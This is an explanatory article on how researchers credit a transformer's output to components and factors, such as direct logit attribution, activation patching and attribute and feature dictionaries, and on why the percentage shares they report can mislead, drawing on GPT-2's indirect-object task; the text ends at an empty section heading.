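# Measuring how much each factor contributes to a transformer's output, and how percentage shares can mislead

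## What is being divided when an output is credited to factors?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain those scores by the network's internal workings. Researchers often split the score for one particular answer into amounts and credit each amount to a part of the network or a kind of information, such as which word occurred or where it stood in the sentence. They tend to report each amount as a percentage. What the percentage means depends on which number they divided and how they divided it.

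In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) carried out one such analysis on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to finish a sentence in which one of two names is repeated, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that has occurred only once, in this case "Mary". The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time.

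### The residual stream and the logit difference

At every token position the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token and, in GPT-2, for its position as well. Each layer then adds something to it. An attention layer adds the outputs of its attention heads (GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each), and these bring in information from other positions. An MLP, a small feed-forward network, adds a vector that it computes from the one position alone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this additive view the standard one. On their account a component can only remove what an earlier component wrote by adding its negative. The vector at the end is therefore a plain sum:

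$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

To score a candidate token, the network multiplies this final vector by a fixed vector for that token, its unembedding vector $u$. The result is the token's logit (leaving aside the normalisation that GPT-2 small applies just before this step). The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities.

Softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Most analyses therefore divide up a logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-2 small, after "A report about the Impressionists", assigns 2.2 percent to "has" and 0.1 percent to "have". The ratio is about 22 to 1,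 and its natural logarithm, 3.1, is the logit difference. On the name task, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

Choosing to divide a logit difference determines which factors can receive credit. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a tiny model for the name task, with one layer and two heads. One head's output aligns best with the sum of the two names' vectors, so it raises both names' logits together, while the other's aligns best with the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's. Dividing the logit difference gives nearly all the credit to the second head, which separates the names, even though both heads raise the correct name's logit.

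### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head performs two operations, and they use different weights. It first computes how strongly the current position $i$ should draw on each position $j$ up to and including itself. The head does this by comparing a "query" vector at $i$ with a "key" vector at each $j$, and softmax turns the matches into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. It then transforms the residual stream at each source position with a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

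$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions a head reads from is entirely separable from what it moves out of them. Information can therefore change a head's output in two ways. It can be in $x_j$ and pass through $W_{OV}$, or it can alter the queries and keys and so shift the weights $a_{ij}$ toward a different source.

The formula is a sum over source positions, so a researcher can also split one head's credit among them. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this, then adds the amounts over whole stretches of the prompt to compare how much two parts of the input contribute to the next token. But each amount is credited to a position, and by the middle layers the vector at a position holds a mixture of several tokens. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the problem with the phrase "Once upon a", which should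 continue with "time". Suppose the vectors at the second and third positions contribute 10 and 4 logits. If "upon" makes up half of the second vector and a quarter of the third, it contributes 5 + 1 = 6 logits, but a count by position would give it 10.

### Direct logit attribution

The final vector is a sum, and multiplying it by an unembedding vector is a linear operation. It follows that one can multiply each term separately and add up the results afterwards. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out this method, known as direct logit attribution. For a component that writes the vector $c$, the contribution to the name task's logit difference is

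$$c \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

Imagine a residual stream with only two numbers in it, an embedding of zero, and a Mary-minus-John direction of (2, −1). Three components write to it:

| Component | Vector it writes | Contribution in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.0 − 0.5 = +2.5 |
| Head B | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.0 + 0.5 = +1.5 |
| MLP | (−0.25, 0.5) | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.0 |
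| Sum | (1.75, 0.5) | 3.5 − 0.5 = +3.0 |

The contributions add up exactly to the logit difference, and one of them is negative, which is also common in real networks. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, on a task where it had to label sentences with invented words after seeing twelve examples. The correct label led by 0.68 nats (the natural-logarithm unit used for logits). Attention heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66, heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. The small remainder comes from rounding and the rest of the network.

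Such a sum is exact because it is an accounting identity. Gao and Gao use it to tell which components write the answer, but they point out that an identity cannot test whether the heads they named are enough to do the task. The sum credits each nat to the last component that wrote it. In their model, the heads in layers 21 to 29 find the right label and carry it to the final position, but much of what they collect reaches the output through later components, so the sum credits that portion to those components.

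### Patching, ablation and two kinds of effect

Researchers intervene on a component to find out what it does for the rest of the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes patching as overwriting some internal activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-specialists, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

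Ablation removes a component's information by replacing its output with another value. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's output on another input drawn at random. The last option is the same operation as patching. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They argue that zero is arbitrary and that later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which remove the information about which name a head was passing on but keep the information that it was passing on a name.

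Either intervention can measure a total effect or a direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect of changing a component as the change in the output when everything after that component is recomputed. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the original run. The paper shows that direct logit attribution amounts to the direct effect, up to its sign, of replacing the component's output with zero. In the table above, zeroing Head A has a direct effect of −2.5 logits. If Head B depends on Head A and writes nothing without it, the total effect is −4.0. If Head B responds by writing twice as much, the total effect is −1.0.

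Papers differ somewhat in what they count as a direct effect. When Wang and colleagues measure a head's direct effect on the output, they freeze all the other heads but let the MLPs recompute, so their measurement includes effects that pass through MLPs.

### Components and factors

Two kinds of head matter most for the name task. Name mover heads act at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. They attend to the earlier names and copy the name they attend to into the prediction. Wang and colleagues identified three, in the tenth and eleventh layers, and found that on average these put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The four S-inhibition heads are in slightly earlier layers. ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence, the repeated name.) They attend mainly to the second "John", and their output enters the name mover heads' queries and reduces those heads'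 attention to the first "John". When the researchers replaced the output of all four S-inhibition heads with output from sentences about other people, the name mover heads' attention shifted back toward "John".

The S-inhibition heads affect the logit difference mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend. Their direct effect is not large, so direct logit attribution would largely miss them.

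A head is a component, a part of the network with its own weights. A factor is a kind of information, and components and factors need not match one to one. Wang and colleagues found two factors in the output of the same four S-inhibition heads. The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name and steers the name movers away from "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal carries the place where that name first occurred and steers them away from that place, whatever word is there. Both signals matter, but the position signal matters more. The position signal also involves more than one group of heads, since earlier heads that detect repetition appear to produce it and the S-inhibition heads pass it on.

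Gao and Gao found a similar arrangement in their labelling task. The residual stream at a label word holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. Later heads pick up the label through their value weights and the class through their key weights. Measuring how much that vector contributes therefore measures a place in the network, where the label and class are combined. Measuring the class's contribution requires first separating it from the label, and the result depends on how this is done.

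### From contribution to share

A share is a contribution over some total:

$$\text{share of } k = \frac{\text{contribution of } k}{\text{total}} \times 100\%$$

Percentage shares are appealing because they reduce an experiment to one number without units, which makes heads or models with very different logits seem comparable. Wang and colleagues report that a circuit of 26 heads achieves 87 percent of GPT-2 small's performance on the name task, since ablating the heads outside it changes the logit difference by 0.46 from the original 3.56. Gao and Gao report that fourteen heads carry half of the direct change when the correct label flips in Qwen3-4B, and that eight do in SmolLM3-3B. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of 50 models trained on a problem about elliptic curves, attributes less than 15 percent of the variance in the logits to all attention heads combined.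 These percentages of an output come from three different calculations: performance that survives an ablation, a running total of direct contributions, and a fraction of variance.

A percentage reported alone hides several choices, including whether the researcher divided the output by head, by source position or by factor, and which denominator they used. In Gao and Gao's example, attention in the last six layers supplies 0.66 of a net 0.68 nats. That is 97 percent of the net, but 73 percent of the sum of the three listed amounts' absolute values.

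The choice of reference value, the state against which a contribution is measured, can determine whether any effect appears. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads running at the final position and replaced the output of all other heads there. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the correct label lost its entire lead, and keeping a random set of heads did no worse than keeping the named ones. When the replacements came from closely matched prompts, keeping a slightly larger set of 79 heads preserved about 60 percent of the lead.

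Dividing an output among factors also requires a rule for interactions. If removing either of two factors alone lowers the output by 2 logits and removing both lowers it by 3, the separate effects add up to 4, and the rule has to specify which factor's credit to reduce by the extra logit.

Finally, a share may describe direct or total effects. When the correct label flips, the attention heads in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B directly account for 0.36 nats of a 1.33-nat change, or 27 percent. Gao and Gao also patched twenty heads from those layers and let the rest of the network recompute, and these heads accounted for 1.08 of 1.80 nats, or 60 percent. The two measurements used different prompts and slightly different sets of heads, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of the gap probably reflects the heads' effects through later layers.

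## How can a head's output be split into named factors?

Direct logit attribution gives each head a single score in logits. To measure the contribution of a factor, such as a name's identity or its position in the sentence, researchers split the head's output into a sum of vectors and name each one. Because the scoring step is linear, the vectors' contributions add up to the head's total however the output is split. In practice, researchers split it by the token or earlier component it came from, by an attribute of the input, or by features that a second network has learned.

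### By source token

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, $h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$, so it splits into one term per attended position without extra modelling.

Suppose a name mover head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary", 0.1 on "John" and 0.3 on other words. The head would add 4 logits to the logit difference if all its attention were on "Mary", and subtract 4 if it were all on "John". The other words add nothing. "Mary" then contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 logits and "John" contributes 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4, for a total of 2. "Mary" therefore contributes 120 percent of the total and "John" contributes −20 percent.

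In GPT-2, the value vector a head computes at each position includes a bias that does not depend on the input. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output however the attention is distributed. Splitting the output by source token divides that constant among the positions in proportion to their attention, so a heavily attended token is credited with a larger share of a contribution that would be the same whichever tokens the head attended to.

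### By upstream writer

The vector at each source position is itself a sum of everything that earlier components wrote there. If $c_j$ is what component $c$ wrote at position $j$, and we leave normalisation aside, the head's output becomes

$$h_i = \sum_{c} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, c_j$$

where $c$ runs over the embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs. In the example above, suppose that the embeddings supply three quarters of what the head reads at each name and that an early MLP supplies the rest. The embeddings then contribute 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 logits and the MLP contributes 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The total is still 2, but the shares are now 75 and 25 percent, and they belong to writers instead of words.

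The same expansion works for a head's queries. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) wrote the query of a name mover head as a sum of one term for each earlier head and a remainder that covers the embedding and the MLPs. They found that the scale in the network's normalisation step varies little from prompt to prompt, so they replaced it with its average over the dataset to keep the sum linear.

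Splitting by writer gives one term per component, and a single component can carry several factors. The term for an S-inhibition head, for example, contains both the token signal and the position signal, and this split cannot separate them. Each writer's output can be expanded in terms of earlier writers, but the terms soon become unmanageable. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two points. They avoid the problem by splitting the residual stream afresh at every layer, so that each connection they trace crosses only one layer.

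### By attribute of the input

Splitting by attribute starts from the prompts. The researcher lists the properties in which the prompts differ, runs the model on many of them, and looks for a vector that goes with each value of each property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this for the name task in GPT-2 small with three attributes. IO is the name that occurs once ("Mary", the indirect object), S is the repeated name ("John"), and Pos records which of the two comes first. They approximate the activation $a(p)$ on a prompt $p$ as

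$$a(p) = \bar a + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}} + r(p)$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation over all prompts and $r(p)$ is whatever the other terms miss. Their preferred way of finding the attribute vectors is to average. The vector for "IO is Mary" is the mean activation over all prompts in which IO is Mary, minus $\bar a$. The random choice of the other name and of the order cancels out in the average, which leaves what those prompts have in common.

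Makelov and colleagues used 20,000 prompts with 216 names to compute such vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified. They call the resulting sets supervised dictionaries because the researcher supplies the labels.

The researchers also tried least squares, which chooses all the vectors together to make the remainder as small as possible. Each vector is then the average of what remains after subtracting the other attributes' vectors. Averaging has the advantage of treating each attribute separately. The vector for one attribute does not depend on which others the researcher listed, and an attribute that leaves no linear trace in the activations gets a vector close to zero. But averaging fails when attributes overlap. If the list also included the typical gender of the name, averaging would count the gendered part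 of "Mary" twice, once in the name's vector and once in the gender's. Averaging worked well on the name task because the three attributes vary independently there. The researchers recommend least squares for other tasks.

To test the vectors, they edited activations. To change IO from "Mary" to "Anna", they subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the one for "Anna":

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{IO = Mary}} + u_{\text{IO = Anna}}$$

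The benchmark was to replace the whole activation with the one the model computes when the prompt actually contains "Anna". The edit and the benchmark led to the same predicted word more than 80 percent of the time. This figure is less informative for S, the repeated name, because the model often predicted the same word as the benchmark without any edit. Presumably, changing the repeated name seldom changes the right answer.

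The choice of attributes matters as much as the method. Makelov and colleagues tried describing each prompt by its first, second and third names, which seems just as natural, but the resulting vectors approximated the model poorly. A large remainder can therefore mean that the researcher picked the wrong attributes, even if the model's activations split neatly along others.

On ordinary text there is no short list of names and orders to work from. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used a split that applies to any text. They took many sequences of equal length and wrote the residual stream for sequence $c$ at position $t$ as

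$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all sequences and positions, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over sequences at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions within sequence $c$ minus $\mu$. The last term is the remainder. This is a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard method for separating the average effects of two factors.

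Song and Zhong compared the size of the position vectors with that of the whole centred stream. The ratio, averaged over layers, was 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text, 0.78 for the language model BERT, 0.30 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Llama 2. Llama 2 uses rotary embeddings, which bring in position when a head compares queries with keys, as Kamath and colleagues note. Its attention can therefore depend on positional information that is absent from the residual stream, so the low ratio need not mean that position matters less to Llama 2. Each ratio compares the largest stretch in the position vectors with the largest stretch in the centred stream, so the ratios are not shares, and 0.84 for position does not leave 0.16 for everything else.

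A sequence's context vector is its average over all positions, so it captures roughly what the text is about. The identity of the word at a particular position falls mostly into the remainder, which Song and Zhong acknowledge is not negligible and contains token-specific information. Separating position from context, as they do, is therefore different from separating position from token, even though the two can look alike in a chart.

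### By learned feature

When nobody knows the right attributes in advance, researchers can train a second network to find candidates. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation $a$ and rebuilds it from a large stock of learned directions $d_k$, of which it may use only a few at a time:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad a = b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k + e$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $b$ is a learned constant, and $e$ is the error. Training makes the error small while penalising the sum of the coefficients $f_k$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each feature can be stronger or weaker, whereas in the supervised dictionaries a name is either present or absent and its vector always has the same length. The features have no names, so a researcher has to label them by looking at the inputs that activate them.

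Makelov and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the same heads and compared them with the supervised dictionaries. The autoencoders trained on name-task prompts used up to about 25 features per activation, while the supervised split uses three vectors. The researchers could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO by swapping two to six of these features. They often had to change 32 or more features to see a clear effect with autoencoders trained on general web text, which did about as well as autoencoders whose directions stayed random throughout training. The researchers did not tune the autoencoders exhaustively, so better ones may well be possible.

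An autoencoder can also miss a factor that matters. One name mover head in the eleventh layer has both IO and S in its query, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The autoencoders reliably found features for individual IO names there but few for individual S names. The IO vectors are slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, more S features appeared. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation, and a longer vector counts for more in the reconstruction even if it has no greater effect on the answer.

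The same gap affects shares. To measure how much of an activation an edit replaces, Makelov and colleagues give each feature a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{(f_k d_k) \cdot (\hat a - b)}{\lVert \hat a - b \rVert^2}$$

where $\hat a$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. The weights add up to 1, so they are percentage shares of a vector. Take two features that contribute (3, 0) and (1, 2). Their sum is (4, 2), with squared length 20, and the weights are 12/20 = 60 percent and 8/20 = 40 percent. If the network scores the answer along the direction (0, 1), though, the first feature contributes nothing to the logits and the second contributes everything.

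The four splits can also work together. Kamath and colleagues calculate how strongly a head $h$ connects a feature $s$ at one position to a feature $t$ at a later one as

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\big) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ the feature directions, and $O_h V_h$ the head's output and value matrices. Each amount belongs to one feature, one source position and one head at once.

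### Splitting where the head looks

All the formulas so far treat the attention weights as given, which can leave out the interesting part of the computation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and a split by source credits the earlier "Sally". Kamath and colleagues don't consider this a useful explanation because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another.

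An attention score compares the vector at the attending position with the vector at a source position. If each vector is the sum of a position part $p$ and a content part $c$, multiplying out gives four terms:

$$(p_i + c_i)^\top W (p_j + c_j) = p_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W c_j + c_i^\top W p_j + c_i^\top W c_j$$

Here $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. Song and Zhong plotted the four terms separately for heads that take part in induction, the copying of a pattern seen earlier in the text. In a head that attends to neighbouring words, the position-position term accounted for most of the attention pattern. In heads that attend to an identical word, or to the word after it, the content-content term accounted for most of it, which suggests that these heads match words rather than rely on a memorised distance.

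In the first layer of GPT-2, no averaging is needed because the weights already store token and position vectors separately. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) expands the scores into six terms, the four above plus two for the query bias. In two of the heads, the token-token term for the word piece "iens" is highest for "sap", the piece that comes before it in "sapiens".

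These amounts do not translate directly into attention because softmax cancels any term that is the same for all the attended positions, as it does with logits. Kamoda and colleagues therefore drop the key bias from their analysis. This cancellation can also make a share of a score misleading. Suppose one source gets 5 points from position and 2 from content, while another gets 5 and 0. Position supplies 71 percent of the first source's score, but the first source gets about 7.4 times ($e^2$) as much attention as the second entirely because of content.

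Softmax also turns sums into products. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) approximates the first-layer attention of GPT-2 small as a positional preference multiplied by a content factor, then rescaled to sum to one. For the six heads he studied, the approximation typically put about 5 percent of the attention on the wrong positions. He sets the position part to zero where a word attends to itself, measures other positions relative to that, and leaves the rest in the content factor. Choosing a different reference position would have changed the amount assigned to position without changing the attention.

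*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) builds on Song and Zhong's split and turns the four terms into shares. It studies image models: one trained on labelled images and DINOv2, which learned without labels. Both cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Average the vectors at each patch position over 5,000 images and subtract the overall mean. The result is the position factor. Everything that remains in a patch's vector after subtracting the mean and the position factor is its content factor.
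2. Apply singular value decomposition to the query-key matrix $W$. This writes $W$ as a sum of independent modes, each with a query direction $u_m$, a key direction $v_m$ and a strength $\sigma_m$.
3. Project each factor $F$ onto $u_m$ and each factor $G$ onto $v_m$, and compute the "energy" of the pair, $\lVert z^Q_{F,m}\, \sigma_m\, z^K_{G,m} \rVert^2$, where the $z$'s are the projections.
4. Normalise the energies and combine them over modes and heads to get a profile for each layer.

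In both models, the content-content pair had the most energy, followed by content-position. In every layer, content-position had a larger share of the energy in DINOv2 than in the other model.

These results depend on several conventions. The content factor is defined as what is left over, so it includes anything that depends jointly on position and image, which Song and Zhong would have kept in a separate remainder. Squaring removes signs and widens gaps, so amounts of 3 and 1 become 9 and 1, and a share of 75 percent becomes 90. The paper's appendix divides each energy by the total over all modes for the same head and the same kind of pair. The shares therefore add up to 100 percent separately for content-content and for position-position, so they show how each kind of interaction is distributed across modes but not which kind is larger. Comparing the kinds requires a total that covers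 all of them.

The researchers checked the split by training linear classifiers to recover a patch's position. The classifiers succeeded on the full vectors of the early layers but did no better than chance on the content factor. That failure is close to guaranteed, because subtracting each position's average gives every position the same mean. Makelov and colleagues cite a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess when every class has the same mean. The content factor could still hold positional information in a nonlinear form.

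For language models, the corresponding work splits attention scores by attribute or feature. Makelov and colleagues did this with their supervised vectors for the name mover head in the eleventh layer. Most pairs of attribute vectors contributed almost nothing. The exceptions included S in the query with S in the key at the first "John", and Pos with Pos at both names, as the account by Wang and colleagues would predict. IO paired with IO contributed negatively, which lowers the scores for both names, so the head in effect relies on Pos to choose between them. They combined this with the split by writer and found that the S-inhibition heads supply the S and Pos parts of the query, while the IO part comes from the two name mover heads one layer earlier.

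Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features instead, and call the result QK attributions, after the query and the key. They write the residual stream at both positions as features plus a constant and an error, and multiply out. The score becomes

$$\sum_{k,l} f_k\, g_l\; d_k^\top W\, d_l + \text{terms with the constants and errors}$$

with $f_k$ and $g_l$ the feature strengths on the query and key sides. One of their examples asks Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, or red. The features that the relevant heads read from "banana" did not make clear why the answers differed, but different heads carried them in each case. The pairing of "yellow" with "banana" raised the score in one group of heads and lowered it in the other, while "red" with "banana" did the reverse. To test this, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in those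 heads' queries. The attention shifted between the two groups and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The method explains attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on the scores of competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

### The movable constant

Even when a split reproduces the output exactly, its shares may be arbitrary. Suppose a token and its position each contribute 2 logits, for a total of 4. If we add 1 to the contribution of every token and subtract 1 from that of every position, the model's outputs stay the same on every input, but the shares change from 50/50 to 75/25. With two possible tokens, A and B, and two possible positions, the amounts are:

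| Split | Constant | Token A | Token B | First place | Second place | Total for A in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 1 moved to tokens | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Centred | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

Measuring the output cannot show whether the first row is better than the second, because both predict the same total for each of the four combinations. Moving 3 logits instead of 1 would make the token's share 125 percent and the position's share −25 percent.

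The editing test doesn't help either. An edit subtracts the vector for one name and adds the vector for another, so a constant added to both cancels out. The dictionaries could therefore pass the test equally well with very different shares. The problem also appears in the theory of least squares, where Makelov and colleagues prove that an independent attribute with no effect on the average activation gets the same vector for each of its values, but that vector need not be zero.

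Centring removes this freedom by requiring each factor's contributions to average zero over the dataset and putting the overall average in a separate constant term. The table then has exactly one solution. The averages in the supervised dictionaries and in Song and Zhong's split are centred this way. Centring also changes what is being measured. The token's +1 is now its contribution relative to the average prompt, and 2 of the 4 logits are in the constant term and belong to neither factor. A researcher can report the token's share as 25 percent if the total includes the constant, or 50 percent if it doesn't.

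The centred amounts also depend on which prompts are averaged. If A occurs in three quarters of the prompts, the average token contributes more, so A exceeds the average by less. The constant rises to 2.5, token A falls to +0.5, and first place stays at +1. The token's share of the amount above the constant drops from a half to a third, although the model has not changed.

The original problem returns when attributes are correlated. Suppose token A always comes first and token B always comes second, so the only totals are 4 and 0. After subtracting the constant of 2, the remaining +2 and −2 can be credited entirely to the token, entirely to the position, or to any mixture of the two. All of these splits are centred and fit perfectly.

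When token and position are only partly correlated, averaging and least squares give different results. Suppose A comes first in three quarters of its prompts, B comes second in three quarters of its own, and the two tokens are equally common. The prompts with A now average 3.5 logits because A comes first more often, so averaging gives A an effect of +1.5 instead of +1. It gives first place +1.5 for the same reason. The prediction for A in first place is then 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5, which is 1 too high. Least squares recovers the correct +1 for both because all four combinations occur and the effects add. As the correlation approaches 100 percent, however, least squares relies on fewer and fewer prompts to separate the two effects.

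Makelov and colleagues worked through a real case of this ambiguity. They replaced their three attributes with two, each a name combined with the order of the names. One can then take the vector for Pos, add half of it to the IO vector and half to the S vector, and get exactly the same reconstruction:

$$\big(u_{\text{IO}} + \tfrac12 u_{\text{Pos}}\big) + \big(u_{\text{S}} + \tfrac12 u_{\text{Pos}}\big) = u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

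When fitted to GPT-2 small, this version gave nearly the same reconstructions as the original and largely reproduced this pattern. Position no longer appears as a separate factor, and its whole share is now assigned to the names. Centring cannot determine the split, because what moves between the vectors varies with the order of the names. The sum does not require halves either, and a third and two thirds would work as well.

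Researchers can avoid some of these correlations through their choice of data. In Song and Zhong's split, every sequence contributes one vector at every position, so position and sequence are uncorrelated. The name-task prompts combine random names in both orders, which keeps the names independent of the order. But some properties of these prompts still always occur together. Whenever "Mary" comes first, "John" comes second, so "the correct name came first" and "the repeated name came second" are true of exactly the same prompts, and the vector for Pos could be labeled with either one.

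## How were the token and position signals of S-inhibition heads separated?

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is "John", and it first appears as the second name. The S-inhibition heads could use either fact to steer the name movers away from "John", and running the model on this sentence doesn't show which they use. Wang and colleagues built other sentences in which only one of these facts holds, and copied the heads' output from those sentences into a run on the original.

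### Six versions of a sentence

The researchers used three changes to a sentence:

1. **Random names.** They replaced each name with a random one, using the same replacement at every occurrence. The repeated name still first occurs in second place, but it is a name that the original sentence doesn't contain.
2. **Swapped first positions.** They exchanged the two names in the opening clause. "John" is still the repeated name, but it now comes first.
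3. **Swapped roles.** They changed the second "John" to "Mary", so the repeated name and the place where it first occurs are both the opposite of the original.

Combined, these changes pair each token signal (original, random or inverted) with each position signal (original or inverted). For example, swapping both the roles and the first positions makes "Mary" the repeated name but leaves the repeated name in second place.

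For each version, Wang and colleagues saved the output of the four S-inhibition heads and patched it into the run on the original sentence. They then let the rest of the model recompute, so the results are total effects. They chose not to freeze the later heads because the name movers depend on one another, and some backup name movers take over when the main ones fail. The table gives the logit differences, with "Mary" as the correct name throughout. The example sentences are shortened, and the last column comes from a rule explained below.

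| Sentence supplying the heads' output | Token signal | Position signal | Measured | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | random | original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | inverted | original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John gave | original | inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob gave | random | inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
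| Mary and John … Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The two signals conflict when only one is inverted. When only the position signal is inverted, the heads steer the name movers away from "John" but also away from the first position, where the original sentence has "Mary". The model then prefers "John" by 0.99 logits. When only the token signal is inverted, the model still prefers "Mary", by 1.77 logits. The preference follows the position signal in both cases, which is fairly direct evidence that this signal is the stronger of the two.

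When both signals are inverted, "John" leads by almost as much as "Mary" did originally, and the name movers now attend to the first "John" and copy it. Random names shift the name movers' attention only part of the way. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two signals together account for the whole average gap between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

### The fitted rule

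To summarise the six results, Wang and colleagues gave each signal a number. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for an inverted one. $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one. The logit difference is then roughly

$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

Both coefficients can be calculated from the measurements. The three results with the original position signal average 2.59, and the three with the inverted signal average −2.04. The position coefficient is half the gap between these averages, or 2.31, because going from 1 to −1 covers two units. The same calculation for the token signal gives averages of 1.28 and −0.70, and a coefficient of 0.99. According to the rule, inverting the position signal therefore lowers the logit difference by 4.62, and inverting the token signal lowers it by 1.98.

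With both signals inverted, the rule gives −2.31 − 0.99 = −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. Its largest error occurs with only the token signal inverted, where it gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32 and the measured value is 1.77. Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 7 percent of the baseline logit difference, although the rounded values in the table give 7.8 percent.

All six measured values are higher than the rule's predictions, by an average of 0.28 logits, because the rule has no constant term. Adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the mean error to about 3 percent. The constant would represent a small preference for "Mary" that does not depend on the four heads' output. A likely source is the rest of the network, which is still processing the original sentence.

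The lack of a random condition for position is a more serious gap. A random name gives the heads a token signal that is irrelevant to the original sentence, but with only two names in the opening clause, the repeated one has to come either first or second. Setting $S_{\text{pos}}$ to 0 therefore describes a case that nobody measured. With the original token signal, inverting position lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, but the experiment can't show whether most of that fall comes from losing the correct position signal or from adding the wrong one.

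This also limits which comparisons are fair. The coefficients for position (2.31) and token (0.99) can be compared because both describe inversions. Position's coefficient is 70 percent of their sum, but the percentage would change with a different total. Comparing the 4.54 logits lost by inverting position with the 1.10 lost by randomising the token would exaggerate the difference between the signals, because inverting a signal makes it wrong, while randomising it only makes it irrelevant.

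### Where the signals come from

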